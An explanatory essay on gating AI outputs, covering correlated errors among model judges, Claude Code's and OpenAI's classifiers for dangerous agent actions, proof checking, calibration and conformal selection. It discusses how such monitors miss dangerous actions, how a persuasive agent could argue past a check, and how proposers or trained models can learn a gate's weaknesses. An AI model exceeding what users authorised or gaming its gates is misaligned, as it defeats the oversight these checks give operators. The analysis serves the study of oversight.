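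Even an independent gate isn't always worth adding, because every gate rejects some good candidates. Five gates like these would reject 41 of the 100 real reports. In the earlier queueing example, a real bug was worth 600 minutes and a review took 30. At those values, the second gate saves the reviewer 153 reports, or 4,590 minutes, but rejects nine real bugs worth 5,400 minutes. It is worth adding only if reviewers are so scarce that a minute of their time is worth at least 18% more than their wages.

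The gate that takes less work per candidate should normally go first, to reduce the total work. The order doesn't affect which candidates pass both gates, provided neither gate uses the other's verdict. But a good automated gate makes bad candidates rarer, so because of the rarity effect, a reviewer may catch a smaller share of them after that gate than before it.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

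Many operators use language models as automated gates, and the evidence is fairly consistent that these models share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better and compared their mistakes. Their main group contained ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

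$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

For ten judges the result is about 3.5. However many judges an operator adds, it can never exceed $1/\rho$, or about five.

Better models shared more of their errors. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

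Choosing weak judges for their independence can make a group less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined leading models with small ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose to 3.8, but on the main test a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. The mixed group did better on a second set of questions, where the leading models were much less accurate.

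The sources disagree about whether it helps to use a model from another company for the second check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same one. Both found that accurate models tend to share more errors, so using two suppliers is at best a partial remedy.

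Voting among models has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but a vote couldn't identify which one.

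In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied two gates in series. The first was Jev, a fast classifier that marks an answer against a list of criteria and reports its confidence. Cases where Jev was unsure went to a language model. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Adding the second gate improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the thresholds were chosen using the correct answers.

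Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Human raters often follow conventions that the written criteria don't mention, so several judges that apply the criteria literally would all differ from the raters in the same way. The combination still saved money, because the language models cost between 16 and 325 times as much as Jev. Reducing use of an expensive gate is a good reason to put a cheap one before it, even when accuracy hardly improves.

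People and machines can also miss the same errors. Anthropic's testers caught an even smaller share of the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed than of dangerous commands overall. An operator adding a gate therefore needs to know what share of the bad candidates that pass the earlier gates the new one will catch, which may be far lower than its overall catch rate.

### Automated reviewers that trust another tool's output

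Two gates can also share mistakes because one reads the other's output. Many companies combine a language model with a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. The analyser can raise a false alarm, such as "nothing checks this index before the program uses it", or give a false assurance that the check exists.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured how language models respond to each kind of mistake. They collected pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. They then asked models to audit the functions, giving them true notes, false assurances or false alarms from an analyser they had built. Anyone who read the function carefully could have refuted the false notes.

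False assurances made some models miss more flaws. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes, but 64% with false assurances about the same operations. Four of seven models tested later lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes increased it. Deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of the fixed functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms, apparently because an alarm made it look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

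The models that seemed immune to false assurances called most functions flawed whatever the notes said. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved a model's verdicts towards the note's claim. Across the seven later models, false assurances moved verdicts 16 percentage points further than false alarms did, with a plausible range of 10 to 24. Liu and Gao chose this hypothesis before running those models, although nobody outside the team recorded the date. All the functions were in C or C++, and the models saw each one on its own, so the size of the effect may differ in a complete codebase.

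This resembles a radiologist overlooking a tumour that the AI didn't mark. A false alarm draws the reviewer's attention to a place where they can discover the mistake, while a false assurance gives them a reason not to look. If an analyser wrongly reports that code is safe and the language model accepts this, the two checks together provide little more protection than one.

Telling the model to be sceptical didn't reliably help. The best instruction worked on the first set of functions and failed on a new one. It worked better to check each of the analyser's claims in a separate request and then show the auditing model which claims had failed. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points on 300 new pairs, and didn't lower it when the notes were true. A second model improved by about half as much, a gain that could be due to chance. An operator could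 also leave the assurances out, since true notes improved accuracy by only about two points in the two models for which Liu and Gao compared full notes with none.

### The two stages of Claude Code's classifier

Claude Code's classifier for dangerous actions also has two stages, but an action can run if either stage clears it, whereas a bug report in the first example had to get past both gates. An action is blocked only if both stages object to it, so the shares to multiply are the shares blocked rather than the shares passed.

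The first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones, while the full pipeline blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones. The second stage therefore releases about 95% of the harmless actions the first stage blocked and about 11% of the dangerous ones.

Whether this is a worthwhile tradeoff depends on the consequences of blocking an action. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous (an invented share).

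| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 849 | 0.7 |
| Both stages | 40 | 1.7 |

The second stage prevents 809 unnecessary blocks and lets about one more dangerous action run. It is worth having if one dangerous action does less harm than about 780 unnecessary blocks.

When the classifier in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method, and the session continues. According to Anthropic, an unnecessary block results in a single retry. If a retry takes half a minute, 780 of them take six and a half hours. If every block instead interrupted a person for five minutes, the total would be 65 hours. Because a retry takes so much less time than an interruption, the gate can be stricter, and for an action that could destroy a company's data, the first stage alone would be the better choice.

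However, blocks cause little disruption only if they are rare, because Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. With the first stage alone, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions on average, so long sessions would regularly return to the user. With both stages, it would take about 5,000 actions.

The classifier doesn't check file reads, which can't change anything, or edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review and undo later. It also doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken agent can't argue for its action. Anthropic found that including the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Withholding them can help keep mistakes at one stage from carrying over to the next, as can hiding the AI's marks from a radiologist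 until after the first reading.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Another automated stage with the same information would probably make the same mistake. The user knows what they meant and could answer in seconds, so these are good cases to send to a person.

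### OpenAI's Auto-review

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files but can't use the network. It used to ask the user before doing anything outside the sandbox. With Auto-review, a second agent decides whether to allow the action, taking into account what the user asked for and how much harm the action could do.

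One example of the effect covers 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and Auto-review assessed the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user therefore answered three questions instead of 720. These proportions will vary with the work and the settings.

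A user can read three questions carefully, but all three concern actions that Auto-review had already denied, so the user can correct an unnecessary denial but can't stop any dangerous action among the 713 that were approved. The whole system therefore catches no more dangerous actions than the sandbox and Auto-review do together.

In tests on invented cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic reports a rate of 83% for its classifier, measured on 52 real actions. On invented cases, the classifier stopped 94.3% of 1,000 attempts to send data to places it shouldn't go. These figures don't establish which system is safer, because the two companies tested on different cases.

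OpenAI also found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This figure shows that Auto-review rarely blocks requests that users would approve, but is weaker evidence that the approvals were right, because many users approve almost everything. Trębacz and colleagues also found in their own tests that such checks can be misled, and they don't regard Auto-review as a guarantee of security.

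### Proposing errors and then validating them

An agent whose action is blocked can usually try again, but a correct proof of an open problem may be the only one among hundreds of attempts, so a filter that discards it could lose a discovery. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore limit false negatives first, for example by rejecting no more than 5% of valid proofs, and then look for the filter that rejects the most invalid proofs within that limit. This reverses the usual Neyman–Pearson approach described earlier, which limits the share of bad candidates that pass.

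If an operator judges filters by how many proofs an expert reads for each valid one found, a filter can do well by being far too strict. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed proofs are valid. A filter that passes 10% of the valid proofs and 0.5% of the invalid ones would give the expert about seven to read, two of them valid. The expert would read only about 3.5 proofs for each valid one, but the filter would have rejected the other 18 valid proofs. The operator can rule out such filters by setting a limit on false negatives before comparing filters on this measure.

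With that limit in place, rejecting more invalid proofs can only reduce the expert's work. The number of readings per valid proof found is one divided by the precision.

Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, separates the search for errors from the decision about whether they matter. A model searching for errors has to go through the whole proof and consider everything that could be wrong, while a model validating a proposed error only has to examine one claim. Nie and colleagues tested this with a single model on research-level proofs, measuring how often it scored a randomly chosen flawed case higher than a sound one. The result was 0.68 when the model judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged specific proposed errors, where 0.5 is guessing.

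The procedure has three steps:

1. A proposer examines the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and lists anything that might be wrong. It always has the full proof available for context.
2. A validator considers each proposed error separately and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this 16 times for each error.
3. The system rejects the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts for any one error reaches the threshold.

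The proposer can raise many false objections, provided the validator is very good at dismissing them, because one confirmed error is enough to reject the proof. Suppose the proposer raises 20 false objections to a valid proof, and the validator wrongly confirms each with probability 1%, independently of the others. The system then rejects the valid proof 18% of the time. To stay within the 5% limit, the validator can wrongly confirm only about one false objection in 400.

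Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with asking a model 16 times for its verdict on the whole proof and counting the votes. More votes helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off, as one would expect when a model keeps repeating the same mistakes. The table applies their results for research-level problems to the 1,000 proofs in the example, assuming that each filter rejects the full 5% of valid proofs.

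| | Invalid proofs rejected | Proofs the expert reads | Valid proofs found | Readings per valid proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Voting | 35.9% | 647 | 19 | 34 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 431 | 19 | 23 |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 62.3% | 388 | 19 | 20 |

These results are probably somewhat optimistic because, for both voting and OSVerify, the team chose the threshold that worked best on the same proofs it used to measure performance. An operator has to choose the threshold in advance, so some of the gain may disappear on new problems. When only 2% of proofs are valid, an expert using the best filter still reads 19 or 20 to find a valid one.

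The team also ran OSVerify, using more capable models, on 11 of OpenAI's AI-written mathematics papers. It found mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions held after revision. All 11 papers would therefore fail a check that required them to be free of errors but pass one that required only a true main result. Where an operator draws the validator's line between minor and serious errors depends on the purpose of the check, and would differ between a rough proof sketch and a paper about to be published.

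### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Experts would still have much to decide even if a filter never passed an incorrect proof. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026) ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all listed as open in an online database. An automated check, also based on a language model, narrowed the results before mathematicians graded them.

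| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Candidate solutions after the automated check | 212 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and a meaningful answer to the problem | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

The automated check had a precision of about 30% counting all correct proofs, 6% counting only those that also answered the problem meaningfully, and 2% counting only those that were also new. Of the 13 problems answered meaningfully, eight had already been solved in the literature. The database listed them as open only because nobody had connected the old solutions to them.

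Myers and Asher (2026) discussed the study in a chat forum for users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Myers noted that if the AI had written its proofs in such a language, a computer could have separated the 137 fundamentally flawed solutions from the 63 correct ones. This check would have helped much less with deciding whether the solutions had proved anything interesting. Experts would have had 63 proofs to read instead of 212, but 50 of the 63 would still not have answered the problem in a meaningful way.

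Novelty is particularly hard to settle, because a single forgotten paper can disprove it. Within a week of publication, Feng and colleagues reclassified one of their new solutions as an independent rediscovery, which reduced the total to five. Liu (2026) gives the number as four in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Another Erdős problem that an AI solved in January 2026 had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", where a model reproduces an argument from its training data without citing it. A search for earlier work can reduce these risks, but it can't show that no earlier proof exists.

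### What a formal proof check leaves open

A proof assistant such as Lean is about as strict as an automated gate can be. The author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), acceptance doesn't establish that the statement expresses the intended problem, or that the result is new or significant.

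A statement can be wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) describe an example in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, from the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns how densely spheres can be packed. The conjecture needs an error term with a single constant for all packings. A critic pointed out that the proof allowed a different constant for each packing, which is a weaker claim. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant", and the computer check was equally valid for both.

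A strict proof check can increase the share of mistranslated statements among the results. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests models on conjectures about integer sequences, points out that a mistranslated conjecture is likely to be easier to settle than a correctly translated one. Suppose 5 of 100 formal statements are mistranslated, and a system can prove 60% of those but only 5% of the rest (invented figures). It then proves about three mistranslated statements and five correct ones. The proof checker correctly accepts all of these proofs, but nearly 40% don't prove what the author intended. The problem may often be much smaller. When people reviewed 44 of the *OEIS Open* conjectures that an earlier system had settled, they found no mistranslations.

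In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with complete Lean proofs. Kallel and El Louadi, who are not mathematicians and take no position on whether the results are right, measured how much a person would have to read. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel to check the proofs needs to read only the statements.

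That reading still requires a rare kind of expert, someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics well. The statements contain 218 definitions that OpenAI's system wrote itself instead of using those in Lean's shared library, which many mathematicians have examined. One of the ten results is a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about infinite groups. Its statement is only 223 lines long, but four weeks after publication, mathematicians were still arguing over whether the constructed groups satisfied one of the conjecture's conditions. OpenAI describes the project as "agent-reviewed" in its own records.

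Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine could ever take over this part of the review. Checking mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question requires a formal version of the question, and someone then has to check that version too. The argument shows that formal proof can't establish that a statement matches the intended meaning, and that somebody has to use judgement at some point, but not that a human has to do so at every step. A language model can compare a statement with the original question and catch some mistakes, though it is fallible, like any other check, and may misread the question in the same way as the model that wrote the statement.

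The shortage of experts is the more immediate problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, about half of them unverified. According to Liu, three were withdrawn within days because of a sign error and 14 were revised. If each unverified manuscript took a week to check, one expert would need about seven years to check them all. Submitters could reduce this work by using the shared library's definitions wherever they exist. In OpenAI's August release, one statement needed only three definitions of its own, while another introduced 60, and an expert had to compare each of those 60 with its usual meaning.

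## Setting a threshold from data and checking it in use

An operator using the cost formula accepts a candidate when $p$, the probability that it is good, is above $C/(B+C)$. Nobody can observe $p$, so the operator has to estimate it from candidates whose outcomes are known and keep checking that the estimate still holds.

### Why a stated confidence is not a probability

The easiest way to get an estimate is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13 that were already solved or had faulty statements. The table shows the results for the other 87.

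| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 0.90 and above | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model's forecasts for the 87 problems added up to about 54 expected solutions, but it solved nine. Ranking the problems by forecast was still useful, because the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70.

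Models can be overconfident when judging a finished answer, as well as when forecasting success before an attempt. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. If accepting a good candidate gains 10 and accepting a bad one loses 90, the threshold is 0.9. Accepting would then gain 8 on average if the 98% were accurate, but it loses 8 on average when only 82% of answers are right.

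An operator can't correct this by subtracting the same amount from every model's confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on two of them. Five models' confidence figures were less reliable than those of someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence.

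### Calibrating scores on labelled candidates

To turn scores into probabilities, the operator needs a sample of labelled candidates, meaning ones that somebody has already checked. A common method, Platt scaling, fits the curve

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}},$$

where $s$ is the score and $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers that best match the labelled outcomes. Isotonic regression instead fits a staircase that can rise in any pattern but never falls. This flexibility can make it copy accidents of the sample. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression did so when scores took only a few distinct values, and that Platt scaling was the most robust default.

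The operator should test the result on labelled candidates not used in the fitting. One measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, the operator groups candidates by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of good candidates in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), Platt scaling reduced this error from 0.111 to 0.060 on 484 held-out items, which is still far too large for a threshold of 0.9995.

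The operator also has to calibrate the quantity that the gate uses. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared language-model judges' scores with workers' ratings. After a correction that made the average scores match almost exactly, the share of answers above the acceptance line was still typically wrong by 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly reduced the overall error to at most 0.1 points, but giving every answer the same probability, without using the judges' scores, did about as well.

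A calibrated score can be useless for deciding which candidates to accept. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared several scores for 10,705 answers by a small language model, 81% of them correct. The model's stated confidence had a calibration error of only 0.07, but it took just eight values, and no threshold on it produced a set of accepted answers that was 90% correct. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state had a worse calibration error, 0.22, but was much better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Platt scaling then reduced its calibration error to 0.006. With this score, an operator could accept 62% of the answers without review, and 95% of those accepted would be correct.

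Calibration can correct the numbers attached to a ranking, but it can't improve the ranking. (Alves and Vermeersch tested only one model, and a larger one may be better at judging its own answers.)

Measuring a threshold's performance on the same labels used to choose it can also make the threshold look better than it is. For another of their scores, Alves and Vermeersch chose a threshold that gave 97% accuracy on one part of the data. On the rest, accuracy was 94.2%, so the error rate was nearly twice what they intended.

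### Conformal selection, step by step

Some operators don't need a probability for each candidate. They need to keep the share of bad candidates among those accepted below a limit $q$, such as 10%. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed conformal selection for this purpose. It works with any score, calibrated or not, as long as the scoring model hasn't learned from the labelled candidates. For candidates that are either good or bad, the steps are:

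1. Score $n$ labelled candidates.
2. Score the $m$ new candidates in the same way.
3. For each new candidate, count the bad labelled candidates that scored at least as high, add one, and divide by $n+1$. This gives its p-value, which is small when bad candidates rarely score so high. (It is not the probability $p$ in the cost formula.)
4. Sort the new candidates from the smallest p-value to the largest. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is no more than $qk/m$, and accept the first $k$ candidates.

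The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which statisticians use when they test many hypotheses at once.

Suppose an operator has 99 labelled bug reports, 30 of them bad, and ten new reports. If the operator wants at most 10% of the accepted reports to be bad, the $k$th smallest p-value must be at most $0.01k$.

| New report | Bad labelled reports scoring at least as high | p-value | Cutoff |
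|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 14 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 28 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The sixth report is the last one within its cutoff, so the operator accepts the first six. The fifth is accepted even though it misses its own cutoff, because the rule uses only the largest $k$ for which the $k$th report is within its cutoff. The sixth p-value implies that about 6% of all reports are bad and score at least this high. Ten new reports should therefore include about 0.6 such reports, which is 10% of the six accepted.

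Accepting every candidate that a model is "90% confident" about doesn't ensure that 90% of the accepted candidates are right. Jin and Candès looked for molecules active against an HIV target in a dataset where only 3% were active. They used a standard method whose predictions are right for 90% of all molecules, but about 80% of the molecules it selected were inactive. Because so few molecules are active, a method can be right about most molecules overall even when most of those it selects are inactive.

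The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that any labelled candidate could just as well have been one of the new ones. This condition holds when the labelled candidates are drawn at random from the same stream as the new ones, but not when they come from last year's reports or only from reports that an earlier gate passed.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) apply the method to language model answers in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*. They calculate p-values from the bad labelled candidates alone, which in the example means dividing by 31 instead of 100. Without an adjustment, the example operator would then accept nothing. They therefore multiply the cutoffs by $(n+1)/(n_0+1)$, where $n_0$ is the number of bad labelled candidates, and the operator accepts the same six reports. The adjustment has a large effect when most answers are good. On one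 set of mathematics problems with a 5% limit, it raised the share of correct answers accepted from 0.1% to 94.75%.

The limit is harder to meet when the model makes more mistakes. Qwen3-32B, an open model, got 33.4% of a set of medical exam questions wrong. With 1,000 labelled questions and a limit of 10%, the method accepted 38% of the model's answers, and 9.9% of those were wrong. It also held back almost half of the correct answers for a person to review. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) used conformal selection to decide which computer-written chest X-ray reports doctors could rely on, counting a report as good if it agreed with a radiologist's on at least 12 of 14 findings.

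The limit applies to the average over many batches, so a single batch can exceed it. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the share of bad candidates in the particular set an operator has accepted. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) deals with a continuous stream where the limit has to hold throughout, which is a much more demanding requirement. In a test where about 28% of the model's answers failed, no method could safely accept anything at a limit of 20% or 25%.

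Conformal selection also doesn't replace the cost formula. If five candidates each have a 4% chance of being bad and a sixth has a 40% chance, the average is 10%, so a 10% limit would allow all six. An operator whose costs imply a threshold of 0.9 should reject the sixth, because it has only a 60% chance of being good.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

All of these methods need labelled candidates that represent the whole stream, but in most applications people learn the outcome only for candidates that passed. Suppose a gate usually stops low-scoring bug reports but passes those that come with a working test. If 80% of the low-scoring reports that pass are real, an operator who calibrates on them will conclude that any low-scoring report has an 80% chance of being real, even though most of those without a test may be worthless.

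Estimating the gate's recall requires reviewing a random sample of the reports it stops, because the reports it passes don't show how many real bugs it missed. Suppose the gate passes 200 of 1,000 reports, 180 of them real, and stops 800. The operator has someone review 100 of the 800, chosen at random, and they find five real bugs. Each reviewed report represents eight stopped reports, so the gate probably stopped about 40 real bugs, and its recall is about 82%. Because the sample contained only five real bugs, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 91%.

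Candidates that the gate accepts automatically also need checking, because errors among them may otherwise never be found. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that uses review results to adjust its own threshold. A person reviews every candidate below the threshold and a random share of those above it. The gate raises the threshold after each error found in the random checks and lowers it slightly after each error found below the threshold.

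Suppose the operator wants no more than 10% of all errors to escape review, and randomly checks 5% of the candidates above the threshold. An error found by one of these checks then moves the threshold 170 times as far as an error found below the threshold, partly because it represents about 20 errors, most of which nobody saw.

In tests on harmful requests, text annotation and image labelling, the share of errors the method missed was generally close to the target. But the method needs many errors to learn from. In the example, if each error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the guarantee is accurate to within two percentage points only after about 6,000 errors, which takes six million actions if one in a thousand is dangerous. Gibbs and colleagues offer a version for rare errors that instead limits errors as a share of all decisions.

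They also assume that the reviewer is always right. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A reviewer with the same detection rate would find about one in seven of the errors they were shown, so the operator would badly underestimate how many were getting through.

### Planted items and blind second reviews

An operator can measure how much reviewers miss by planting candidates whose correct answer it already knows. In airport baggage screening, software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns that it was a test only after responding or letting the bag through. The operator doesn't have to wait for a real weapon, and it knows about every test image the screener misses.

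About 200 planted bad candidates are enough to measure a miss rate of around 15% to within five percentage points. The operator should also plant good candidates, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every bad one.

The result applies only to the kinds of error the operator thought to plant. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors, for example if they all come from the same template. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so reviewers may miss a larger share of errors in a stream without planted ones.

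In a blind second review, another person judges a sample of candidates without seeing the first reviewer's verdict or the model's confidence. The sample has to include candidates that the first reviewer accepted as well as those they rejected. Where the two reviewers disagree, at least one is wrong, and the overlap between the bad candidates each finds gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 bad candidates, the second finds 25, and ten are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 20, so they probably found half of all the bad candidates. Their 25 would then be half of a total of 50, of which both reviewers missed 15.

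This estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same things. The error can be measured in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, because the true total was known. The classifier caught 937 commands and the testers caught 143, with 137 caught by both. The overlap method would give a total of about 978, with 35 missed by both. The true total was 1,053, with 110 missed by both.

### How little a small sample proves

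Anthropic's classifier missed nine of 52 cases, so its 17% miss rate has a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. Narrowing the interval to within two percentage points of the estimate would take nearly 1,400 cases.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic says the 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching.

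A sample with no errors only puts an upper limit on the true error rate. If that rate is $e$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-e)^n$. This falls to 5% when $e$ is about $3/n$, so an operator who has seen no errors can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$.

| Cases checked, no errors found | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
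| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The last row shows that a threshold of 0.9999 requires 30,000 error-free cases. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person 5,000 hours. A single error raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases. Even a gate with an error rate of one in 30,000, a third of the maximum allowed, has a 63% chance of making at least one error in the first 30,000 cases.

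The cases needed to set a threshold can also be scarce. Nie and colleagues suggest setting the threshold of their proof filter from a small sample of labelled solutions. But to show that the filter rejects no more than 5% of valid proofs, an operator must test it on at least 59 valid proofs and see no rejections. If 2% of proofs are valid, experts would have to check about 3,000 to find that many.

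The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Fifty bad reports that come from one misunderstanding are closer to one case than to fifty. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly warns that a statistical certificate of the judge's reliability becomes too optimistic when tests run an agent several times.

### When to set the threshold again

A threshold chosen from labelled candidates remains valid only while new candidates resemble them. An operator should collect new labels and set it again in these cases:

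- **The model changes.** A newer model can have less reliable confidence scores than the one it replaces. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated of the models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, behind Google's previous generation. Even the same model, GPT-5, was less well calibrated when set to reason less.
- **The base rate changes,** as it did at curl when the share of real vulnerabilities fell from 15% to below 5% and then recovered. When Alves and Vermeersch moved their classifier to new sets of questions, where the model was right 65% of the time instead of 81%, precision at the same threshold fell from 0.95 to 0.88. By the precision formula, the lower base rate alone would have reduced it to about 0.89.
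- **Proposers adapt to the gate.** If a gate passes 10% of bad reports and each rewording gets a fresh, independent chance, someone who submits 20 versions of a false report has an 88% chance of getting one through. A model that developers train against a gate can learn its weaknesses in the same way.

Random checks are useful against a proposer that adapts, because it can't predict which candidates someone will review. Gibbs and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds even if new candidates depend on the results of earlier checks.

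Random checks can also detect changes that nobody announced. Suppose an operator reviews 50 automatically accepted candidates a week, and normally 5% are bad. An alarm that goes off at six or more bad candidates in a week will be false about twice a year. If the share of bad candidates rises to 12%, as in Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, the alarm has a 56% chance of going off in the first week and an 81% chance within two. For gates where a bad acceptance does serious harm, two weeks may be too long, and the operator should review more than 50 a week or send everything to a person whenever the model changes.

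## Written gates agreed with operators, or reviewers' own thresholds

An operator who has worked out a threshold can write it down or leave it to the reviewers. In a written gate, the operator and the model's developer agree on what evidence a candidate needs, who decides, and what must always be rejected. Otherwise, each reviewer decides for themselves what is convincing, or the software applies a cut-off score that its developer chose for every customer.

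### The argument for writing the gate down

The argument has four premises:

1. The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs.
2. The operator knows those costs better than the developer or any single reviewer.
3. Thresholds that people keep in their heads drift.
4. Nobody can inspect or contest an unwritten threshold.

The first premise follows from the threshold formula and is the safest of the four. Suppose a developer gives two customers the same cut-off of 0.8. Both gain 40 from a good candidate, but the first loses 20 from a bad one and the second loses 760, so their thresholds should be 0.33 and 0.95. With the shared cut-off, the first customer rejects a candidate that has a 60% chance of being good, giving up an average gain of 16. The second accepts a candidate that has a 90% chance of being good, taking an average loss of 40.

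The second premise is only partly true. A company knows which servers and storage accounts belong to it, so it can tell an ordinary file transfer from a leak better than the developer can. But the developer has usually tested the model on far more candidates and knows more about its error rates, and the reviewer knows more about the particular case. All three may know little about the harm to outsiders. This is a reason for the operator and developer to agree on the gate, and for someone to represent the people it could harm.

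The third premise has good evidence behind it, including the fall in detection rate among Anthropic's testers from about 17% to 5%. However, written rules drift too. Anthropic reports that the share of Claude Code's command-line users with a rule letting some shell commands run without asking was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. The drift in written rules was easier to find because Anthropic could count the rules in settings files, while measuring the drift in reviewers' attention took a large experiment.

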